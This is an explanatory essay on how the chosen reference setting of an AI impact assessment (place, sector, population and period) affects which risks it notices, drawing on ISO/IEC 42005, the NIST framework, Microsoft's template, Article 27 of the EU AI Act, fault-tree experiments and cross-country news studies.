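# How the choice of reference setting shapes which AI risks an assessment notices

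## What is a reference setting, and who chooses it?

An AI impact assessment is a structured attempt to identify and weigh the effects of an AI system, or of AI in general, on people and institutions. A hospital might write one before it buys a diagnostic tool, and a software company before it releases a product. Governments and panels of scientists write them about AI as a whole. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) have an international standard for assessing single systems, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). In the final draft, ISO/IEC defined such an assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

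An assessment produces a document that usually describes the system, its data and its intended uses, then lists the people the system may affect, the benefits and harms for them, and measures against the harms. Some methods add a rating. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, use a set of surveys to classify an application's likely impact against ethical principles, then attach practical recommendations to each level of impact. They tailored their first version to Brazil and invited others to adapt it elsewhere.

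Most of the readers ISO/IEC had in mind work inside the organisation. A governing body can check that the system fits the company's values and goals, risk managers can feed the results into their wider risk assessment, and the people who build or use the system can see whether it meets outside expectations. Regulators read some assessments too. The report's format also seems to matter. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) compared a new format with a baseline modelled on existing reports, and participants found that the new one covered the system's components and impacts more broadly. That finding rests on participants' ratings, so it is weak evidence about how many real harms assessors would catch with either format.

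The **reference setting** is the place, sector, population and period for which an assessment asks what could go wrong. The term is not standard, and the literature's "scope", "context" and "system boundary" don't quite match it. ISO/IEC's clause on scope shows why a separate term helps. It tells the organisation to define "the applicability and the boundaries" of the assessment. Its examples are whether the assessment covers the whole system or one component, and whether the organisation is, say, a data provider or a model provider. A team could write such a scope statement without naming a country.

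Scoping is the early step at which assessors decide what the assessment will include. An assessment is narrow if they choose a particular place, sector or population as its setting. A global assessment takes the whole world as its setting, whatever topics it includes, though it may not cover every part of the world. "Narrow" is a neutral description here, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats narrowness as a possible strength. Its guidance on context, *Map*, includes the question of whether a context is "narrow enough to manage AI and its potential negative impacts".

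### Where assessors fix the setting

Four instruments show how organisations make the choice in practice, and they differ a good deal in force.

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, but Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, point out that courts and insurers may come to expect its use as part of due care. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The reference setting applies in Map, which covers identifying risks in context. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the companion Playbook, which contains the detailed advice, afterward.

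ISO/IEC 42005 has been a published standard since May 2025. It too is guidance, open to any organisation of any size.

Microsoft published its assessment form as the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). Under its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft requires every team to complete the template early in a system's development and to get approval from reviewers before development starts. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report on the OECD's AI site, describes the assessment process as current practice.

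Only Article 27 of the EU AI Act is law, and it does not bind anyone yet. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain "deployers", or organisations that use a high-risk AI system: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online edition, lists what the assessment must contain. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. It cited late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment changed only two paragraphs of Article 27 itself, on reusing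 data protection assessments and on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop, so the list that fixes the setting is unchanged.

*Place.* Microsoft's form has the most explicit field, 1.6, which reads "Describe the geographic areas where the system will or might be deployed". It has separate lines for the present, the next release and the future, and its stated aim is to find "special considerations for language, laws, and culture". NIST recommends that organisations understand and document the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed", and suggests analysing "geographic area" among other things. ISO/IEC 42005 has a heading for "Geographical area and languages" in its part on the deployment environment. Article 27 has no field for place; the deployer's own location determines the place.

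All of these specify where the system is used, but its effects can occur elsewhere. Cross-border harm falls outside the setting in which someone assessed the system. None of the instruments forbids an assessor from recording such harm, and NIST lists impacts on "society, and the planet" among the things to consider. But a team that fills in the place field and then looks for harms only there has done what the field requires.

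The sector in a reference setting usually comes from the system's intended use. In Microsoft's form, field 1.8 defines an intended use as "who will use the system, for what task or purpose, and where they are". Article 27 starts from the deployer's own processes and the system's intended purpose. This approach works well enough for a tool that screens loan applications, but it is awkward for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks in many contexts, because these belong to no single sector. Barrett and colleagues raise the concern that one such model could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. Microsoft handles this by repeating the analysis for each intended use and adding a field, 3.2, for unsupported uses, "for which the system was not designed or evaluated". However, the form's detailed table of stakeholders and harms covers only the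 intended uses.

*Population.* Article 27 requires the deployer to name the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context", and then the specific risks of harm to those categories. Microsoft's field 2.2 follows the same order, with a table that lists stakeholders in the first column and each stakeholder's benefits and harms in the others. In both the EU and Microsoft versions, the search for harms therefore depends on who has been listed. ISO/IEC 42005 separates directly affected parties from other relevant ones, which at least prompts assessors to look beyond the people directly affected.

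*Period.* Article 27 requires a description of the period and frequency of use. Microsoft's form has dates for each stage of the system's life, down to "Retired". These dates cover the system's operation, but harm can continue afterwards, so NIST suggests that organisations also plan to track impacts after they have decommissioned a system. The setting can also change during a system's life. ISO recommends assessment throughout the life cycle, and the final draft of the standard lists a change in "the locations and sectors in which the organization operates or anticipates operating" as a trigger for reassessment.

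*Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, is a completed example of Microsoft's template. It covers a 2024 pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about New Zealand's public services. Of the four parts of the reference setting, the place is New Zealand, the sector is public information about government, the population is "Anyone in New Zealand" who wants answers from government websites, and the period runs from planning in July 2024 to retirement that December. The chatbot runs on a global deployment of an OpenAI language model, so the assessors chose one country and half a year as the setting for a product whose main component people use worldwide. That may have been sensible for a short pilot. Outsiders can't judge how well it worked, because the version released under New Zealand's Official Information Act withholds the answers on geographic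 areas and the table of potential harms.

### Who makes the choice

The organisation that builds or uses a single AI system usually chooses the reference setting for its assessment. ISO/IEC lists "establishing the scope of the assessment" among the responsibilities that the organisation should assign to its own people. At Microsoft, the product team writes the assessment and named reviewers approve it. The GovGPT form has three authors (a security chief who also handled AI governance, a solutions lead and a business analyst) and two reviewers (the head of AI and a senior lawyer).

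The EU arrangement is more mixed. Legislators decided which organisations must assess and which headings they must fill in, and the deployer describes its own context under those headings. But "in similar cases" a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, the company that supplied the system. A hospital could therefore end up with a setting that someone else chose for a different hospital. How often this happens will depend on how strictly authorities read "similar". The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments.

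For assessments of AI in general, the choice lies with whoever commissions the work, typically a government or an international body.

### One model in three settings

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a general-purpose AI model. Clinic staff use it to translate medical instructions, such as dosage labels, discharge notes and device manuals, into languages their patients or colleagues read. Three teams each assess the model for this task.

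- For one hospital, over the first year of its contract, assessors would ask whether the model gets doses right in the languages that this hospital's patients speak. They would want to know who checks a translation before a nurse acts on it, what staff do when the service fails at night, and whether patient records leave the building.
- For a national health sector, over perhaps five years, they would ask whether clinics in poorer regions or patients from small language communities get worse translations. They would ask whether one mistake could repeat itself in hundreds of clinics, what happens to professional interpreters, and how the health service would cope if its only supplier doubled the price.
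- For the world, over a decade or so, they would ask which languages the model handles badly and whether the clinics that depend on those languages have anyone able to notice. They would ask which countries could lose access if the supplier, or the supplier's government, cut them off, and who gains influence when clinics everywhere rely on a handful of companies.

Many of the languages in the third list come from the Global South, a loose term for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Conditions vary widely across these places, so a private hospital in São Paulo would have different problems with this model than a rural clinic in Malawi.

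The lists overlap, and a thoughtful hospital team might well raise a question from the third list, but the global team is unlikely to think of the night shift.

### Three things that look like the setting

If the hospital's assessment leaves out an important risk, the narrow setting is an obvious possible cause, but three other things could cause the same omission.

An exclusion clause is a rule in a law or mandate that removes a subject wherever it occurs. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, for example, exempts high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as those that manage road traffic or the supply of water and electricity. Those systems would stay exempt even if the setting were widened from one city to the whole EU. Clauses that exclude military use work the same way.

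Another is the risk taxonomy, a fixed list of risk categories that assessors use to sort or search for harms. ISO/IEC 42005 has a taxonomy of harms and benefits in an annex. Microsoft's form has a very short one, the triggers for what it calls sensitive uses: consequences for a person's legal position or life opportunities, physical or psychological injury, and threats to human rights. Each trigger refers to harm to "an individual", so even a team that applied the list to the entire planet would find no category for a country that loses access to the translation model. The team could record that harm in the open stakeholder table instead, but only if someone had already thought of it.

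NIST recommends assessment teams with varied backgrounds, broad expertise and lived experience, on the grounds that a mixed group is more likely to bring unspoken assumptions into the open. The GovGPT form is a small example of how much an assessment can depend on individual judgement. The team filling it in had to rate the complexity of the chatbot's operating environment, and chose "simple". Microsoft's example of a simple environment is a system in a controlled research setting, but GovGPT was a public website that anyone in the country could use. Another team assessing the same setting might have chosen a different rating.

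These causes often occur together, which makes it hard to say how much of an omission comes from the setting. The cleanest test is to change only the setting, keeping the rules, the list and the people the same, and see whether the missing risk turns up. An omitted risk is a blind spot if the assessors did not record that they left it out. If the hospital team writes "we did not consider effects outside this hospital", readers know where else to look. Without that note, they may take the list of harms for a complete one.

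## How can the choice of setting hide a risk?

The simplest way a setting can hide a risk is by excluding the place where the harm occurs. Suppose a national regulator assesses a voice-cloning service for harm to its own residents, but fraudsters mostly use the service to call pensioners in another country. Even a careful assessment could find little harm, because most of the victims live outside the country it covers.

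A harm can also be negligible in any one setting but large in total. Thousands of employers might buy the same tool for screening job applications, and it might wrongly reject people with unusual career histories. Each employer would find a few doubtful rejections a year. No single employer could see that an applicant the tool rejects everywhere may never get an interview.

Assessors sometimes notice an effect but count it as a benefit, because the gain falls inside the setting and the loss falls outside it. A British bank that replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot would record lower costs and shorter waiting times. An assessment set in Britain would count those gains but leave out the wages lost in Manila because of the same decision.

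Global settings can hide a risk in a different way, because a severe local harm may barely change a worldwide total. For example, a model that removes threats and incitement from a social network might fail on half of the posts in a language that accounts for 0.2% of all posts. Those failures would add only 0.1 percentage points to the worldwide error rate. But if the people who speak that language are living through ethnic violence, the failures could matter more than all the other errors together.

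Whatever setting assessors choose, they may assume institutions that other places lack. A welfare agency might accept that its fraud-detection model wrongly flags some claimants, since those people can appeal, a regulator can investigate and journalists will report any pattern of errors. Where appeals take years and the press isn't free, the same error rate could leave people without income and with nobody to correct the mistake. The assessors would have known about the errors but misjudged how much harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

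### A threshold model

A simple model helps to show which setting misses which risk. Give each risk an expected harm in each country, meaning the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by how bad it would be. Assessors add up the expected harm inside their setting and notice the risk if the sum exceeds a threshold. If *h*ᵢ is the expected harm in country *i*, assessors with the setting *S* notice the risk when

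Σ *h*ᵢ (over all countries *i* in *S*) > *T*ₛ

where *T*ₛ is their threshold. It is higher for larger settings, on the assumption that a panel looking at the whole world can't discuss everything that would worry one government. In the invented numbers below, national assessors have a threshold of 10 units of harm and global assessors have a threshold of 100.

| Risk | National assessors | Global assessors |
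|---|---|---|
| 5 units of harm in each of 40 countries | All 40 teams miss it (5 is below 10) | Notice it (200 is above 100) |
| 30 units of harm in one small country | That country's team notices it (30 is above 10) | Miss it (30 is below 100) |
| A gain of 50 at home and a loss of 300 abroad | The home team misses it (no harm inside the setting) | Notice it (300 is above 100) |

The result in the last row depends on how assessors combine gains and losses. Global assessors who subtract the gain from the loss still get 250, which is well above their threshold. But if the gain at home were 250, the net loss would be 50, and they would miss a loss of 300 to people who had no share in the gain. If all 300 units fell on one country, that country's own assessors, if it had any, would notice the loss. No national team would notice it if it were spread over 60 countries at 5 units each.

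What a global assessment notices depends largely on its threshold. If global assessors also used a threshold of 10, they would notice the small country's 30 units, along with a huge number of other things. If they instead multiplied the national threshold by the number of countries, say 200, their threshold would be 2,000, and they could never notice a risk that all 200 national teams had missed. For the total to exceed 2,000, at least one country must have more than 10 units, and that country's team would have noticed. So a global setting helps with thinly spread harms only if its threshold grows more slowly than the number of countries, or if some countries have no assessment at all.

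An assessment can also hide a risk by assuming that the institutions in its reference setting exist elsewhere. Suppose a system would cause 40 units of harm without safeguards, and courts and regulators in the home country prevent four-fifths of it. The home team records the remaining 8 units. A government elsewhere that copies the assessment also records 8, even if its own courts and regulators prevent nothing and its residents face all 40.

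The model has some serious omissions. It ignores population, although 30 units might be a nuisance in a country of a billion people and a disaster on an island of 50,000. It also measures a lost job and a wrongful arrest on the same scale, which many people would refuse to do.

Expected harm also doesn't show whether harms occur together. An expected harm of 5 in each of 40 countries could mean 40 separate small problems. It could also mean a 1% chance that a model all 40 countries depend on fails everywhere at once, causing 500 units of damage in each country and 20,000 in total. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people perceive risk, gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Its five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent, but their control cables ran close together,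 and a single fire damaged all five.

### What people do with a shortened list

The model also includes a number for every harm, whereas real assessors must first think of the harm. Slovic and colleagues describe their experiments, first published in 1978, on how well people allow for something missing from a list. College students looked at a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a version with three of the six branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

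Someone who allowed fully for the missing branches would move their whole share to "all other problems". The results fell far short of that.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | n/a |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
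| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | n/a |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students with shortened trees moved only about 16% and 28% of the missing share into the catch-all category, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, the psychologists found the same pattern, and people with a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely.

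The mechanics were professionals averaging about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but they seem to have done a little better than that. They moved about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students given the same tree. The groups were small, so the difference could be noise.

A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust completely. It also reports a problem for brainstorming sessions, which is that people who came up with more reasons for failure gave a *smaller* share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Producing the longer list felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that not much else could go wrong. That feeling influenced people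 who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the evidence they could recall.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people can't easily think of the missing causes, they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results supported the first explanation as a broad problem, and unclear categories added to it. Trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

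*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little towards what they believe. If a hospital's list had five rows for clinical errors and one for effects on wider society, its assessors would start with one-sixth of the probability on society. With one clinical row and five societal rows, they would start with five-sixths. Five studies supported this account, and top experts in decision analysis showed the bias too, although it was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. The bias probably doesn't fully explain the car experiments, because equal shares across four categories would give "all other problems" 25%, and all three groups with shortened trees gave it less.

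The original benchmark of 46.8% is other students' estimate, not the true share of breakdowns. If naming a branch inflates its share, the people with the full tree may have been wrong too, in the other direction. The experiments show that answers depend heavily on the list, but they don't show which list gives better answers.

The experiments also varied a list of causes, which is closer to a risk taxonomy than to a reference setting. But settings can shape stakeholder tables like the one in Microsoft's form. A team that thinks only about one hospital might list patients, nurses and IT staff, and that table would work much like a shortened tree. If the experiments carry over, adding a row for "others" would do little to make up for the missing stakeholders. That is an inference from cars to AI, and the task also differs, because the students divided up a known kind of failure and did not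 search for new ones.

### Who gains from a boundary

Two bodies of theory deal with how people choose settings. The more general one comes from Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher who developed critical systems heuristics (CSH), a method for examining the assumptions behind plans and evaluations. Its central idea is the boundary judgement, a decision about what belongs to the system under discussion. According to *A Brief Introduction to CSH*, these judgements determine which observations and values people treat as relevant and which they leave out. They define a "reference system" within which a claim is valid.

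On this account, the British bank's claim that its chatbot is an improvement has no settled meaning until someone specifies which system it improves. The claim may well be true for the bank and its customers. The danger is what Ulrich calls sub-optimisation, making one part better without regard to the whole. Ulrich and Reynolds, in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, add that facts and values depend on each other because both depend on the same boundary. Including Manila gives the assessors a new fact, the lost wages, which may change their view of what the bank ought to aim for. So a wider setting can change what people count as a harm, as well as adding harms to the table. The threshold model can't represent that change because it fixes the units in advance.

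Widening the boundary doesn't make it complete, however. Ulrich (2022) argues in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* that every boundary is partial in two senses. It includes only some of what could be considered, and it serves some parties better than others. Both apply to a global assessment as much as to a hospital's. Ulrich proposes questions that make the boundary explicit, so that people who disagree about it can argue about it directly.

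The other body of theory is about who benefits. Louis Lebel, who has studied the governance of water and other resources in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia, works with colleagues on what they call the politics of scale, which is how people use arguments about scale to justify their control of a resource or to avoid answering for the consequences. *Politics of Scale*, an overview of this research, describes disputes over large infrastructure projects in which supporters and opponents draw different boundaries around the "affected" area. They also differ in the level of detail they consider. One side looks at overall effects on the national economy or energy security, while the other looks at effects on specific vulnerable groups, such as migrants or ethnic minority women.

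*Dealing with Scale*, part of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of the world's ecosystems, distinguishes the extent of an observation from its resolution. Extent is how much area or time the observation covers, and resolution is how finely it separates things. A global assessment has the largest possible extent, but its resolution can be coarse or fine. The moderation model's failures disappear from the worldwide error rate because the resolution is too coarse, and a table with one row per language would show them. The bank's assessment misses the Manila wages because its extent is limited to Britain, so finer resolution within Britain would not reveal them.

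The literature on formal environmental assessment contains similar arguments. *Spatial boundary choice and the views of different actors* (2007) treats the choice of scale as political because it limits which problems, solutions and impacts an assessment can include, and because some parties benefit more from one choice than from another. In *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies*, Miller and Erickson argue that global assessments too often help to exclude some voices from global decisions when they present science within a single unified framework.

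A setting can hide a risk without anyone acting in bad faith. A company that assesses a product only for the countries where it has customers may just be following its legal duties and keeping to its budget. Lebel's examples come from open disputes over resources, where the parties had good reason to know what they stood to gain or lose from a boundary, whereas a product team listing countries on a form may never have thought about it. The theory gives a reason to check who benefits from a setting, but it can't show how often AI assessors choose a setting because it hides something.

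### How much a boundary changes the result

The effect of scale is sometimes small. *Scale and ecosystem services* (2017) examined 12 ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, in a case study in Québec. For seven of them, the researchers compared patterns observed at scales of 1, 9 and 75 square kilometres. The patterns and the relationships between services stayed fairly stable. This is evidence against assuming that a coarser view must hide something, but the comparison varied resolution within one area, so it provides little evidence about what happens when assessors widen the extent. The researchers also found four types of mismatch between the scales at which nature produces a service, people use it and institutions manage it. Cross-border harm from AI looks more like those mismatches than like a change in resolution.

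Google has published a case in which the boundary did change the result. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They got 0.10 watt-hours with a narrow boundary, close to what earlier studies had used, and 0.24 watt-hours with a wide one.

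The wide figure of 0.24 watt-hours includes 0.14 for the AI chips while working, 0.06 for the processors and memory of their host machines, 0.02 for machines kept idle in case demand surged, and 0.02 for cooling, power conversion and other overheads. The narrow figure counts only the chips. It also covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a laboratory benchmark, so the factor of 2.4 between the two figures reflects a change in sample as well as in boundary. With the sample held constant, widening the boundary raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.24, a factor of about 1.7.

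As in the model, whether a factor of 1.7 hides anything depends on the threshold. The factor hardly matters for a single prompt, since even 0.24 watt-hours is less than a television uses in nine seconds. A billion such prompts would use 240 megawatt-hours under the wide boundary and 140 with the chips alone, a difference that would matter to someone planning a power supply. Both totals are probably too low, because they are multiples of the median and a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for that reason, to describe a typical prompt, but calculating a total requires the mean.

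Even the wide boundary excludes model training, networks outside Google and users' devices. These exclusions are not blind spots in the sense used here, because the paper lists them and gives reasons for them. Google doesn't control the outside networks or the devices, and the paper leaves training for later work.

The carbon figure depends on another boundary, which is whether to credit Google for the clean electricity it buys. In 2024, the electricity that Google's data centres drew from their local grids had average emissions of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, or 94 grams after that credit. Elsworth and colleagues use the lower figure, in line with an established accounting standard. With the higher one, which reflects emissions on the local grids, the emissions from a prompt's electricity would be more than three and a half times as large.

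The water estimate has the opposite problem, because it covers many places but lacks local detail. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that each prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, based on an average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour across Google's data centres. In that average, a litre that evaporates in a wet region counts the same as a litre in a region short of water. Google does consider this difference elsewhere, and says that new data centres in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling. But people who depend on a particular river would need the figures for the data centres that draw on it.

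## Do people name different risks when the setting changes?

If a setting can hide risks, people who look at AI from different places should name different risks. Researchers have compared news coverage across countries, stories about the future by Americans and Europeans, and surveys about the world with surveys about single countries. They found differences, though often smaller than one might expect. The causes are harder to identify because the people, the sources and the lists of risks usually changed along with the setting.

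### News from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, compared English-language news from 27 countries. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "facial recognition" and "chatbot", which returned 1,218,058 articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Restricting these to established national news outlets left 235,636 articles, and restricting them further to outlets with a rating for political bias left 163,314. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of those, leaving 42,853 and tilting the sample towards outlets that don't charge their readers. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify the articles. It labelled 32,439 as describing some effect of AI, and 16,312 of those as describing negative effects.

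GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence summary of each of the 47,731 negative effects and sorted the summaries into categories. Two of the researchers had first developed the categories by hand using 1,060 summaries, starting from a taxonomy that another team had drawn from eight government policies and 16 company policies. They had to add 16 categories, including environmental harm, existential risk, and risks related to structure and power. A list compiled from official policies can evidently miss risks that journalists write about.

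The table gives the share of articles that mention the four most common kinds of risk. An article can count towards more than one.

| Risk | All regions | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (job losses, deception, political manipulation) | 50.6% | Middle East, 43.0% | Africa, 55.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% | Asia, 29.5% | Oceania, 38.3% |
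| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, lost creativity) | 14.2% | Middle East, 11.6% | Oceania, 16.4% |
| Content safety (hate speech, sexual deepfakes) | 8.3% | Asia, 6.2% | Middle East, 15.6% |

Existential risk followed with 7.2% and environmental risk with 1.9%. Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six regions, and the rest of the order was nearly the same. The main exception was the Middle East, where content safety ranked above cognitive risks. Allaham and colleagues also describe existential risk as fourth in Europe, but it is fifth in their figures, at 9.0% against 11.5% for content safety.

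The shared ranking comes partly from the way the researchers grouped the risks, because "societal" is such a broad category. It combines economic harm, which about 25% of all the articles mentioned, with deception and manipulation, which about 19% mentioned. If these two are counted separately, legal risks come first overall. If the legal category is also split, into privacy, discrimination and the rest, economic harm comes first.

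The regional labels are also somewhat misleading. Israel supplied 92% of the articles retrieved from the Middle East, the United Kingdom supplied 68% of those from Europe, and Latin America is missing. Four African countries supplied a total of 1,693 articles, compared with 18,399 from the United States. The overall shares are therefore very close to the North American ones (for societal risks, 50.6% overall and 50.9% in North America).

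Allaham and colleagues suggest that English-language outlets may resemble each other because they share ideas of what is newsworthy and because technology companies influence their coverage. An English-language newspaper in Lagos may have more in common with one in London than with a Hausa-language radio station in Nigeria. An outlet's country also isn't necessarily where the harm occurs. A Kenyan website's report on deepfakes of an American singer would count as African coverage.

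GPT-4o also made errors in sorting the summaries. When the researchers checked it against their hand-coded sample, they found 155 of the 1,060 summaries in a plainly wrong category. The comparison between regions would still hold if such mistakes were equally common everywhere, but many of the gaps are only a few percentage points, so uneven errors could account for them. The printed instructions to the model also define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because of a copying slip. The model seems to have relied on the category's name, since it still found about 36 of the 38 examples the researchers had marked by hand.

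GPT-4o did much worse on structure and power risks, finding only about six of the 22 examples in the hand-coded sample, a recall of 0.27. Allaham and colleagues therefore dropped the category, along with five others that the model handled badly. One of those five, system and operational risks, included bad military advice from an AI. Since "Autonomous Weapon" and "Weapons System" were among the search terms, the collection may well contain a good deal about military AI, but the published shares don't show it separately. The researchers explain these omissions, which aren't evidence that the collection lacked such risks.

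News coverage measures how much attention a risk gets, not which risks assessors overlook. Environmental risk appeared in only 1.9% of articles, but that is still about 300, so journalists knew about it. An editor may ignore a well-known risk because nothing happened that week, and an assessor who has read all 300 articles could still leave energy use off the form.

### Six countries and a different list

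*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, July 2025), by the same team, narrowed the comparison to the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A similar procedure reduced 921,057 articles to 12,385 that described negative effects. This time GPT-4o sorted the summaries into the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines many existing lists of risks. On a scale that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the earlier study.

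For each category, the researchers ran a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles in each country with the number expected if every country had the same share. A large result means the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Risk | Lowest country | Highest country | χ² (5 degrees of freedom) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Israel, 25.1% | South Africa, 44.6% | 54.76 | below 0.001 |
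| Malicious actors and misuse | US, 31.1% | Australia, 38.6% | 46.9 | below 0.001 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | Australia, 14.4% | Israel, 21.4% | 28.88 | below 0.001 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | India, 15.5% | Israel, 25.9% | 25.96 | below 0.001 |
| Misinformation | Israel, 15.4% | Australia, 21.9% | 12.69 | 0.026 |
| Human-computer interaction (over-reliance, lost autonomy) | Israel, 6.4% | UK, 10.8% | 11.17 | 0.04 |
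| Privacy and security | US, 14.4% | Israel, 18.8% | not significant | |

With over 12,000 articles, even modest differences can be statistically significant. Cramér's V measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. It is only 0.07 for country and socioeconomic coverage, which has the largest chi-square result. Running seven tests also makes a fluke more likely. A standard correction lowers the cut-off for significance from 0.05 to about 0.007, and only the first four differences in the table would remain significant.

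The contrast between South Africa and Israel depends on very few outlets. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of South Africa's 206 articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of Israel's 266. The gap of almost 20 percentage points is unlikely to be random variation, but the editorial interests of these two websites could well explain it. An odder problem is that the American sample includes Channel NewsAsia, from Singapore, and *The Economist*, from London.

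The differences also don't follow a line between rich and poor countries. South Africa had the highest share for socioeconomic and environmental risks, and India had the second lowest. That category ranked first in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use did in the other four countries. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, reviewed the literature and concluded that Western countries emphasise privacy, while Africa and Asia worry more about technological dependency, state control and jobs. The news study found no significant difference for privacy. Despite its faults, it is probably the better evidence on privacy, because Frimpong's review covers only English-language work and gives two different totals for the studies it included.

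Within the United States, an outlet's politics could matter more than country did across the six countries. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, about 16 percentage points above the American average. The widest gap between countries, from India to Israel, was about 10 points. Right-wing and left-wing outlets also described different victims, though GPT-4o counted them all under the same heading. Some right-wing articles complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

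The headings also make it hard to look for shifts in power or for military use. The MIT list groups concentration of power with job losses and energy use in the socioeconomic and environmental category. It groups weapons with scams and disinformation under malicious use. Allaham and colleagues report only the totals for the seven categories, so South Africa's 44.6% could be mostly about jobs and hardly about power.

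Allaham and colleagues say they lack the expertise to explain the coverage in each country. They recommend news as a supplement to expert assessment, which seems sensible. A team assessing an American product for South African users could read South African coverage for ideas without assuming that a risk's share of the coverage measures how serious it is.

### Citizens and lawyers on two continents

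Journalists write about what has happened or what others are saying, whereas impact assessors have to imagine what might happen. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) used a task closer to an assessor's in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*. In spring 2025 they recruited 100 people online, with 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in each of the EU and the US. Each person drew on their own experience to write a fictional scenario about how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years later, and had to spend at least 25 minutes on it. The researchers ran every scenario through an AI detector and asked people with high scores to withdraw any text that a language model had written. They replaced the 19 scenarios that were withdrawn.

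One researcher coded the scenarios, and the team then discussed the codes. They ended up with six kinds of legal task, five kinds of risk and four kinds of benefit. Each kind counted at most once per scenario, so a group of 25 scenarios could have at most 125 mentions of risk.

| Group | Legal tasks | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| EU legal professionals | 41 | 30 | 23 |
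| US citizens | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| US legal professionals | 53 | 21 | 25 |

Failures of the AI itself were the most common risk in every group. In one scenario, an AI system cites a "completely invented" legal reference. In another, a paralegal trusts an AI summary that leaves out vital facts, and her client loses an asylum case. Legal professionals mentioned socioeconomic harms, such as lost jobs and the devaluation of their expertise, more often than citizens did, but still seldom. Citizens, especially in the EU, were more concerned about losing the human element in settling disputes. US citizens and EU legal professionals raised concerns about bias and injustice much more than the other two groups did.

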